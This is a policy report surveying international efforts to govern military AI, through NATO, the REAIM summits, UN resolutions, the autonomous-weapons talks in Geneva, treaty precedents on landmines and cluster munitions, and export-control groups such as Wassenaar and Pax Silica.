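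NATO itself buys little military AI. Its communications agency plans business opportunities worth €2.7 billion over two years across AI, cyber security, cloud services, command systems and space, according to Soha's *NATO cảnh báo phải sẵn sàng cho xung đột* (2026). That is enough to interest a frontier developer, but probably not to change how it trains its models. Most of the money is in national budgets, so 32 defence ministries would have to write the same clause into their contracts to have that effect.

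NATO members are also used to handling secrets together. Serious checks on a frontier model would reveal how it could help an attacker and how well its developer protects it. Few international bodies could keep such findings safe, but NATO has secure networks and staff with security clearances. Even so, its members often decline to share intelligence with one another, and an American administration might be just as reluctant to share the weaknesses of an American model.

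Countries that want to operate alongside NATO also adopt its formats, and Ukraine develops weapons with the alliance through a joint programme worth up to €50 million. But AI could weaken the influence NATO gains from its standards. Vandier welcomed software's new ability to let different weapons systems communicate without first sharing a standard. If software can do this, armies will have less need to adopt NATO's formats, and NATO will have less opportunity to attach safety requirements to them.

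The most serious objection is the influence of the United States within the alliance. It has a veto, the leading AI models, much of the cloud capacity and many of the weapons, and its government wants developers to move faster. If it blocked a stricter rule, the other members could at most adopt one among themselves, outside NATO's formal decisions.

NATO's remit also limits what it can regulate. It can set conditions for the AI that armed forces use and for the defence of its own networks, but it has no authority over AI that companies train for civilian customers or publish for anyone to download. Military and civilian AI overlap more each year. *Navigating the AI frontier*, a peer-reviewed paper on the lessons of the war in Ukraine, argues that strong regulation of military AI is unlikely, especially through formal organisations such as NATO, partly because the border with the civilian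 sector is blurred.

States outside NATO would have little reason to trust it with wider powers. China would treat a NATO inspection of a Chinese laboratory as military espionage, perhaps correctly. India, Brazil and South Africa belong to BRICS with China and Russia, and could not easily accept safety rules from a Western military bloc. NATO's purchasing conditions avoid this problem because they bind only suppliers who want the contract.

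### Military AI that works without the United States

The Estonian think tank wants European allies to be able to use AI in defence, especially advanced models, without American help. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 strengthened the case for this. Before the summit, European officials already worried that political decisions in Washington could end their access, according to IBTimes UK's *Why OpenAI And Anthropic Have Suddenly Become NATO's Most Powerful New Weapons*. Ukraine has also experienced the risk of relying on American technology, through restrictions on its access to Starshield, the military counterpart of the Starlink satellite network owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX.

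Europe has some of what it needs to develop its own military AI. The German defence company Helsing and France's Mistral AI agreed in February 2025 to develop military AI together. In June 2026 France declared defence AI an essential national security interest, which allows it to use special procurement procedures under EU law. Defence minister Catherine Vautrin said the decision put AI on the same level as nuclear deterrence, intelligence and cryptography, according to the Armenian news site Mitk. France wants to control its systems from development to deployment and depend less on foreign technology.

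European armies depend on American models, chips and cloud services, and they also lack a common system for their models to work with. Ukraine's command system, Delta, links sensors, weapons and units across all its forces, regardless of who made the equipment. EU countries, and often services within one country, run separate command systems that exchange little data. A better model would not help much if it received data from only one army's radars.

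Money is probably not the main obstacle. The highest estimate for sovereign European AI is €115 billion over ten years, or about €11.5 billion a year. European allies and Canada raised their core defence spending by more than $139 billion in 2025 alone, roughly ten times that annual cost. Governments could afford a serious attempt at a military version, although it would cost extra for secure data centres, cleared staff and protected training data, and would compete with ammunition and air defence for funds.

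Clingendael (2025), a Dutch research institute, warned that most equipment from the EU's rearmament programme might not arrive until after 2030, and that the programme had no workable short-term strategy for military AI. It recommended using AI to improve weapons that armies already have or will soon receive, and said the European Defence Agency could coordinate the work. This is more achievable than building a rival to the best American models, but it would leave Europe dependent on those models for the hardest tasks.

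A separate European effort could also make it harder for allies to fight together. The GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* describes the main danger as "unmanaged decoupling", in which NATO pursues interoperability and the EU pursues technological independence without keeping the two compatible. France's decision could add to the problem inside Europe if every government uses special procedures to favour its own suppliers.

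Lynch wants NATO to standardise on one common AI model and interface for commercial and national partners across the alliance. That would solve many compatibility problems, but whoever supplied the model would have leverage over every member's intelligence. The European Council on Foreign Relations warns that common standards built on American software would replace fragmentation with dependence. NATO could instead standardise the data formats and test methods, publish them, and let any company's model connect. European ministries could then buy American models where they are best and switch if access ended or a supplier refused to meet the principles.

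## Military AI rules led by smaller states

NATO's principles apply only to its members. Since 2023, a few smaller states, some of them in the alliance, have sought support for rules on military AI from a much wider range of governments through three routes.

| Route | Who leads | How states decide | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summits on responsible military AI | The Netherlands and South Korea; Spain hosted the latest | Each government chooses whether to endorse | Three voluntary texts |
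| UN General Assembly | Austria on autonomous weapons; the Netherlands and South Korea on military AI | Majority vote | Yearly resolutions, not binding |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | The Netherlands chaired the expert talks; Austria, Brazil and five others pushed for a treaty | Consensus of 128 parties | Two more years to draft an instrument |

The summits cover every military use of AI, from logistics to advice on targets, while the talks under the convention cover only autonomous weapons, some of which use no AI. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

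### The summits in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) grew out of a motion the Dutch parliament passed in 2021, which called on the government to work on a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Dutch News' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023), the motion led to a conference in The Hague in February 2023. The governments there agreed only to a voluntary Call to Action.

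Most of the 25 points in the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023) are acknowledgements. Governments recognised that they could not foresee all the risks of military AI, undertook to keep humans responsible for decisions, and invited one another to write national strategies. They did not rule out any weapon or use. They also noted that adopting AI too slowly may put an army at a disadvantage.

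Such a text was easy for the United States and China to endorse, and both did. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57 states that agreed to it, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. But both countries preferred other routes. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported that the United States presented its own framework and China recommended working through the UN.

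South Korea hosted the second summit in September 2024, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain as co-hosts. The resulting Blueprint for Action was more specific. In its text, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), states agreed that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" and that humans should control every step critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that work on responsible AI should not hamper research.

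The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) reports 61 supporters, including the United States but not China. The nuclear passage alone is unlikely to explain China's refusal, because Xi Jinping agreed on a similar point with President Biden two months later. India and Israel attended without endorsing the text, and the organisers excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024).

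The third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, produced the most practical text but had the least support. In the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *REAIM Pathways to Action*, governments recommended legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, tests against defined uses, audit trails, incident reports and a named official responsible for military AI in each country. They also suggested crisis communications and visits to one another's facilities. Much of the wording is still soft. For example, states should "consider" assessing risks before deploying a system.

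| Summit | States attending | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 80 | 57 to 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | 96 | 61 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 85 | 35 at the summit, later 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 countries, including 24 NATO members, Japan, Kenya, Pakistan, Singapore and Ukraine. India, Brazil and South Africa are absent. So are Poland and the three Baltic states, which are among the allies most exposed to Russia.

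Delegates gave several reasons for the fall in support. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that tension between the United States and Europe made some governments wary of signing anything together. A UN researcher who advised on the process said that others were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear that their adversaries will ignore them. These causes are impossible to separate because the text became more specific as transatlantic relations got worse.

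Governments also left some of the most demanding proposals out of the A Coruña text. After the first summit, the Netherlands set up a Global Commission of experts, which published its report in September 2025. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, found that the text included only two of the commission's five core recommendations. It omitted a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. The A Coruña summit ended with no indication of whether there would be a fourth.

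### Votes in the General Assembly

No single state can block a resolution in the General Assembly. Resolutions on weapons go first to its First Committee, where every UN member has a vote, and then to the full Assembly a few weeks later. The figures below give votes in favour, against and abstaining.

| Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152 in favour |
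| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166 in favour |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| Military AI, 2025 | – | 167–5–5 |
| AI in nuclear command systems, 2025 | – | 118–9–44 |

Austria led the first resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Computer Weekly (2023). The United States voted for it and China abstained. Committee votes in favour fell in 2024 and 2025 but recovered to 163 in October 2026, so support has stayed broadly stable.

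The resolutions have also brought more states into the discussion. Many UN members do not belong to the weapons convention and so have no say in its decisions. In 2024 the Assembly arranged talks in New York for 2025, the first on this subject to include all states (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024).

The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the separate resolutions on military AI to take ideas from the summits to a wider audience. The American position had moved a long way by the 2025 vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the United States voted against that year's resolution alongside Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, even though it did little more than arrange informal talks in Geneva. China neither opposed it nor abstained.

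Some of the resistance on nuclear weapons came from middle powers. The UN General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. France and Britain voted against the resolution, as did the United States and Russia, and every other nuclear-armed state either voted against it or abstained. Britain had co-hosted the Seoul summit, where governments called for human control of nuclear decisions in a non-binding text. A government may keep humans in control and still object to a UN demand that it do so.

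The size of the majority also depends heavily on what states are asked to support. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution that, in the Red Cross's description, called for the negotiation of an instrument. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 130 states that have at some time supported a legally binding instrument. By early September, only 76 had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft then under discussion in Geneva.

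### The talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its members add a protocol for each type, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so one objection can block a new protocol. They still agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had come to rely on them.

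Agreement on autonomous weapons has been much harder to reach. In 2013, governments agreed to discuss them. At the 2021 review conference, most members wanted some limits, but the United States and Russia opposed them, and the meeting ended with a vague statement, according to The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing*. In 2023, the members told a group of government experts to write the "elements" of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair revised a single draft from session to session, and in September 2026 the group agreed on a text that defines the weapons.

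Under the two-tier approach under discussion, states would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with the existing laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. States would regulate all other autonomous weapons, for instance by limiting the targets a weapon may attack, the area it covers and the time it operates.

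Governments disagree about which autonomous weapons to ban. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles over open sea would almost certainly remain legal. A drone that searches a town for people carrying rifles is a harder case. The International Committee of the Red Cross would ban it because it targets people, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Under a narrower rule, an army could use the drone if it could show that the software reliably distinguished fighters from civilians. China has said it supports a ban, but it defines the banned weapons narrowly as systems that nobody can stop once they have started, which few armies would want.

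Before the review conference of November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening treaty negotiations. Belgium was the only NATO member among them. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. On the last night, delegates argued with the Russian representative over a few words, and the talks ended at almost 4:45 on Saturday morning.

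States agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that the secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said that states were putting the problem off for two more years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

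The new mandate improves on the old one because the experts can now write an instrument, not just its elements. But Russia or the United States can block a treaty in 2028 as easily as in 2026. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, described the difficulty in Geneva as a balance between countries with "the power" and countries with "the majority".

### Landmines and cluster munitions

Smaller states have twice left this forum and written a treaty without the countries blocking them. After the 2021 conference, campaigners called the convention a dead end and suggested that willing states agree first and then pressure the others. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* noted that this approach had largely worked with anti-personnel mines.

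In May 1996 the convention's members tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. A core group that included Austria, Belgium, Mexico, Norway and South Africa prepared the text with campaigners and the Red Cross. At the final negotiations in Oslo, a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, failed to get them and stayed out. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

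Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. It invited willing states to Oslo in February 2007, a few months after the convention's members had failed to open negotiations on a ban. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin.

About 160 states now belong to the mine treaty, and they have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. The cluster munitions treaty has about 110 members, which have destroyed roughly 1.5 million of these weapons, containing nearly 180 million bomblets. The United States, China, Russia and India have joined neither treaty, nor has South Korea, which helped start the military AI summits. Brazil, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, never joined the cluster munitions treaty.

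The treaties still affected some of the states that stayed out. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, and about 40 have stopped. In 2014 the United States adopted most of the ban as its own policy everywhere except the Korean peninsula. President Trump loosened the policy in 2020 and President Biden restored it in 2022. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped making them, partly because political approval for foreign sales had become difficult to get.

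War has weakened this restraint. Biden sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster-munition treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the mine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. The mine treaty does not let a state leave during an armed conflict, and Ukraine declared in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations instead.

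States can also get around a veto by going to the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority within a week. China, which had abstained, joined the treaty in 2020. States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could try the same route. The 130 that have supported a binding instrument outnumber the original signatories of the mine ban treaty.

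### Whether the precedent fits military AI

Anti-personnel mines were unusually easy to give up. They cost a few dollars each, so a ban threatened no large industry. Inspectors could count them in a depot and watch engineers blow them up. A 1996 study for the Red Cross, endorsed by officers from several countries, concluded that the mines had rarely made much difference to the outcome of a war.

Military AI is different in each of these ways. Armies expect to use it in intelligence, planning, air defence and drones, and large companies expect to sell it to them. Autonomy is also partly a matter of software, which makes it hard to inspect. An army could send a remotely piloted drone the code to choose its own targets shortly before an attack and delete it afterwards, and an inspector who examined the drone before the upload or after the deletion would find nothing illegal. Autonomy can also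 give a large military advantage, because a drone that selects its own targets can keep operating when jamming cuts the link to its pilot. Five NATO members would not give up mines while they feared a Russian invasion, so they are unlikely to give up drones that work under jamming.

The comparison with landmines is closer for weapons that target people. An anti-personnel mine is itself a crude autonomous weapon, because it explodes under whoever steps on it without anyone choosing the victim. The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. Such a treaty would let armies keep automatic missile defences and most other military AI. Smaller states would have a better chance of agreeing on this than on rules for AI in general, although checking compliance would be just as hard.

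Supporters of a treaty do not expect Russia or the United States to sign at first. They argue that a ban stigmatizes a weapon and makes it harder to sell, finance and defend in public, even in countries that reject the ban. Textron's decision is good evidence for this. Many buyers of military drones are in Europe, and a manufacturer might drop an autonomous anti-personnel mode if European members of a treaty could not buy it. A company that sells general-purpose AI would face less pressure, since most of its revenue comes from civilians.

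Stigma also depends on outsiders knowing what happened. Investigators can identify a mine from its fragments, but after a drone strike they may be unable to tell whether a person or the software chose the target. The audit trails that governments recommended at A Coruña could settle the question, although the army under suspicion would hold them.

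## Export-control and supply-chain groups

Governments can also control who may buy equipment before anyone uses it to build a weapon or train a model. An export-control group is a set of states that agree on a list of sensitive goods to license or refuse, which each state applies through its own law. Most of these groups deal with dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced chips. The first group dates from 1949, so there is evidence on how they work from long before any AI forum existed.

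### How members coordinate

The members' technical experts first agree on a list of items to control, describing each one precisely enough for a customs officer to recognise it, usually by size, speed or accuracy. Each government then writes the list into its own law and requires exporters to apply for a licence, so that officials can check the buyer and the intended use. A government that refuses a licence tells the others, because the buyer could otherwise try another country.

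Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, gives two reasons for countries to coordinate their export controls. A control does little if the buyer can get the same goods elsewhere, and it hurts the strict country's exporters if their competitors can still sell. One uncooperative member can cause both problems. If five countries make a certain machine and four refuse to sell it to a missile factory, the factory buys from the fifth, whose manufacturer gets the orders its rivals gave up. The other four countries lose sales with almost no gain in security.

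| Group | Members | Common control list | How members decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949–1994 | 17 at the end, all US allies | Yes | Unanimity, including on exceptional sales |
| Missile Technology Control Regime, since 1987 | 35, including Russia but not China | Yes | Consensus on the list; each licenses its own sales |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996 | 42, including Russia but not China | Yes | Consensus on the list; each licenses its own sales |
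| Chip-equipment alignment, since 2023 | United States, Netherlands, Japan | No, three national lists | Private talks |
| Pax Silica, since December 2025 | 24 by June 2026 | No | Each chooses which declarations to sign |

### CoCom and the Toshiba-Kongsberg sales

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in January 1950. The United States and its allies used it to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc and China. Its members eventually included Japan, Australia and every NATO state except Iceland.

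CoCom had little legal or administrative weight. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes a "gentlemen's agreement" without a treaty, run by about a dozen permanent staff on roughly $500,000 a year. The members kept secret lists of nuclear items, munitions and dual-use goods. They also had to approve exceptional sales unanimously, so Denmark could in principle object to an American export. In practice the United States used the veto most often, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?*

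A government that ignored a veto broke no international law, but in the early years it risked losing American aid. A 1951 US law denied aid to any country that let strategic goods through to the Soviet bloc. The United States could make this threat because it was paying to rebuild several of the other members.

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules began in 1981, when Toshiba Machine, a Japanese firm, and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state arms maker, started selling the Soviet Union advanced milling machines and the computer controls to run them. The machines could shape quieter propellers for Soviet submarines, which the US Navy tracked by their noise. Toshiba Machine had told Japanese officials that it was exporting a simpler model, and CoCom had no inspectors to check. A trading-company employee reported the sale in 1985, but the Japanese government accepted Toshiba Machine's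 denials until the United States presented its own evidence.

The punishment also came mainly from Washington. On 1 July 1987 nine members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, as Almendron's *The Return of Export Controls* recounts, and a year later Congress barred federal agencies from buying from either corporate group for three years. How much the machines helped the Soviet navy is disputed, since its submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived. Norwegian police found that firms in other CoCom countries, including France, had made similar sales, so CoCom's controls had probably been leaking for years.

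### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Two years later they joined Russia and other states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods and does not target any particular country. India joined in 2017.

The change in membership also ended the veto that CoCom members had over each other's sales. Under Wassenaar, each government decides for itself whether to export listed technology. A member that refuses a licence notifies the rest, but they can still approve the same sale. Members need consensus only to change the lists, so a single state can prevent new technology from being added.

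Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has impeded updates to the arrangement's lists and forced other members to adopt controls outside it (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The other members cannot expel Russia, because the arrangement has no procedure for expulsion and any decision would need consensus. Some experts suspect that Russia stays partly to gather intelligence on what the others consider sensitive.

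Updates could be slow even without Russian obstruction. In 2013 the members agreed to control "intrusion software", tools that break into computers undetected. Security researchers objected that the wording also covered the tools they used to find and report flaws. The members narrowed the wording in 2017, but the United States did not issue its own rule until 2021, a delay of eight years in which several generations of AI models could become obsolete.

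Several members have since worked around the arrangement by copying one another's controls, such as those on quantum computers. The United States encouraged this in September 2024 when it introduced export licences for quantum computers and some advanced chip-making tools but exempted exports to countries with equivalent rules.

### The Missile Technology Control Regime

The G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. Its members refuse by default to export any complete rocket or drone that can carry 500 kilograms, about the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for at least 300 kilometres. They judge less capable systems and most components case by case.

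The regime's clearest success was helping to stop the Condor II, a missile with a planned range of about 1,000 kilometres that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq. The project relied on European firms and struggled after their governments restricted supplies. Argentina cancelled it in the early 1990s, although lack of money and American pressure also contributed.

The controls delayed India's development of cryogenic rocket engines, which burn super-cooled fuel. In 1993, under American sanctions, Russia withdrew its promise to teach India how to make them and sold it finished engines instead. India had to develop its own and first flew one successfully in 2014. The delay affected a space launcher more than India's military missiles, which use other fuels and which India continued to build.

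The regime failed most clearly with suppliers outside it. North Korea sold missiles and missile technology to Iran and Pakistan in the 1990s, and China supplied Pakistan with short-range missiles. The political scientist Dinshaw Mistry found in *Containing Missile Proliferation* (2003) that supply controls slowed many programmes and, combined with American diplomacy, helped to end some, but did not stop determined states that could find help elsewhere.

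North Korea sold substitutes for controlled missiles, but no country outside American influence yet sells a substitute for ASML's best machines for making AI chips. China's effort to build its own machines looks more like India's effort to build rocket engines, except that China has far more money and engineers.

### Aligning controls on chip-making equipment

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan restricted sales of chip-making equipment to China through private talks, without waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement to act. The first case arose during President Trump's first term, when the Dutch company ASML had a Chinese buyer for an EUV lithography machine that contained too few American parts for Washington to block the sale. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with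 the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment. The export licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine.

The United States imposed much broader chip export controls on its own companies in October 2022. It reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands in January 2023, which the three governments did not publish. Japan's new licensing rules took effect that July, and Dutch rules covering the more advanced of ASML's older DUV machines followed in September. The whole process took less than a year. Russia could have blocked it in the Wassenaar Arrangement, where decisions require consensus.

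However, the three countries' rules differed. The United States restricted sales to particular Chinese chipmakers that Dutch and Japanese firms could still supply, as ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* reported. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* put China's 2024 spending with the five leading toolmakers at $38 billion, which was 66% more than in 2022 and made up 39% of the companies' revenue. The purchases were legal, and some were probably stockpiling by buyers who expected tighter rules.

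The controls still had an effect. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that China's stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since late 2023, to 340 or more. When factories use these older machines to make advanced chips, only about 40% of the chips on a wafer work, compared with the usual 80%. So China can make AI chips without EUV machines, but far more of those chips are defective, and China has difficulty making them smaller.

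By cooperating, the Dutch also regained the right to decide on each sale of two ASML DUV models that both governments wanted to restrict. After the Netherlands updated its rules in September 2024, ASML announced that licensing for those machines would move from the American authorities to the Dutch.

The US Congress may soon take much of that discretion away. Under the Senate version of the MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, American diplomats would have 150 days to persuade allies to adopt comparable controls, with a possible 90-day extension. If they failed and further delay would seriously harm American security, the Commerce Department would have to apply US restrictions to the foreign machines. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that in early December the last of the committee chairs involved agreed to attach the bill to the annual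 defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Legislators softened one provision so that ASML's engineers could service restricted machines in China with American permission. Earlier drafts would have barred them from doing so.

The Dutch government has lobbied hard against the bill. A foreign ministry spokesperson called such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Freedom Bunker, *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant*, 2026). The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters on a visit to Beijing that the Dutch wanted to stop the bill from passing (Zhang, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, 2026). ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that a wider ban would speed up Chinese competitors.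 The argument is self-interested, but the case of the Indian rocket engine supports it.

European politicians also complain that Washington wants to stop sales of Dutch machines to China while letting American firms sell AI chips there. Another bill in the defence package would partly address this complaint by blocking sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others as powerful, for at least 18 months.

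The United States, the Netherlands and Japan were enough to control exports of chipmaking tools because all five leading toolmakers are based there. But the three countries never settled how far the controls should go or who would decide when they disagreed. The United States has the most leverage, so in practice the Dutch and Japanese governments have been negotiating over how closely and how quickly to follow it.

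### Pax Silica from Washington to San Francisco

In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a wider group on AI supply chains that covers chips, critical minerals, energy and advanced manufacturing. Eight partners attended the founding meeting in Washington, but the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) did not sign its declaration, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*. The UAE and Qatar joined in January 2026 and India in February.

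In June the group grew to 24 members, among them Germany, the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden. The European Commission signed the founding text for the EU on 25 June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The supply-chain group had also begun to promote a view on how to regulate AI. The same week, 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said governments should not view AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026).

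Ten states signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The text, which appears in full in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure that the signatories want to protect. The technologies are those whose theft or illicit transfer would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military advantage or undue economic leverage. The infrastructure includes the ports, power systems, networks and digital platforms on which AI supply chains depend.

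The signatories resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- safe harbours and secure supply-chain hubs
- the security and resilience of AI itself

The declaration contains no binding duties. The ten governments affirmed a "shared endeavor" and agreed to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", so each keeps its own law. They did not adopt a control list, agree to share licence refusals or set penalties. Pax Silica therefore lacks the main features of an export-control group. The working groups could add them. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that officials at the retreat discussed what the groups might deliver over the following six months.

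Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later, according to a Financial Times report cited by A News. By 5 December, no published report showed that any of them had signed. They remain members of Pax Silica through the earlier declaration, so the delay may mean little, but it coincides with the Dutch, German and EU objections to the MATCH Act.

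### Why India and the Gulf states joined

India wanted better access to American technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed it in a middle category of countries that would need licences for advanced chips. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May, but Indian developers still depend on processors from Nvidia and Google. Bhandari (2026) points out in *India Signs the Pax Silica* that the founding declaration promises trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. India also wants a place in supply chains that companies are moving out of China, and its firms already make power equipment for large data centres.

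Bhandari expects India to keep hedging against dependence on the United States, and urged the US government to assure partners that it would not withdraw technology arbitrarily. Three months later, the US government withdrew two of Anthropic's models from every foreign user, including users in Pax Silica countries.

The UAE and Qatar have energy and capital but need American chips, which the UAE had struggled to get. The UAE officially cites secure technology, innovation and economic growth as its reasons for joining Pax Silica, and it has a separate AI partnership with Washington. Neither Gulf state has published terms that guarantee it chips in return for joining.

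### Influence over American controls

Pax Silica could be a security arrangement that gives partners a say over American policy, or a way for the United States to bind them one by one. Some evidence supports the first view. The declaration does not name China, which made it easier for India and the Gulf states to sign. A footnote lets participants read "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official term since September, as ordinary "artificial intelligence". The partners also have good reasons of their own to protect ports and factories from sabotage, or to stop the theft of chip designs.

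American export policy, however, placed new restrictions on three of the nine partners, Singapore, the UAE and Israel, within a week of their signing the declaration of common purpose. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department released a new rule on advanced chips on the day of the signing. It took effect four days later. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) explains that the rule requires new licences for chips going to Singapore and the UAE, with exceptions for some companies, as well as to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. It also makes it harder for Israeli companies to have their own advanced chip designs manufactured.

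The rule has a serious security purpose, because Chinese companies can rent computing power in third countries instead of smuggling chips home. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that provides Chinese companies with remote computing power equivalent to more than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Partners might well have accepted this limit if Washington had negotiated it with them. Nothing published suggests that it did so through Pax Silica.

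The rule also treats partners differently. Chip designers qualify for easier treatment if their headquarters are in Taiwan or in a country on one of two American lists. One list consists of most Wassenaar members, and Israel has never joined Wassenaar. The new country-based licence requirements did not cover Japan, South Korea, Britain or Australia, but they did cover Singapore. These differences will make it difficult for the governments to bargain together, whether or not Washington intended to divide them.

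The partners have so far had little influence on export controls through Pax Silica. CoCom members could vote on exceptional sales, including American ones, whereas Pax Silica members learn of a new American rule when Washington publishes it. But joining has not forced members to follow the American position on safety. Eight of the 20 countries that launched the Call for Control in September, including Singapore, Australia and the UAE, were already in Pax Silica and signed despite Washington's opposition.

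### China's draft controls on AI technology

China objected to the San Francisco Declaration. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said countries should not form exclusive groupings on AI, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). A month earlier, however, Beijing had drafted its own export controls.

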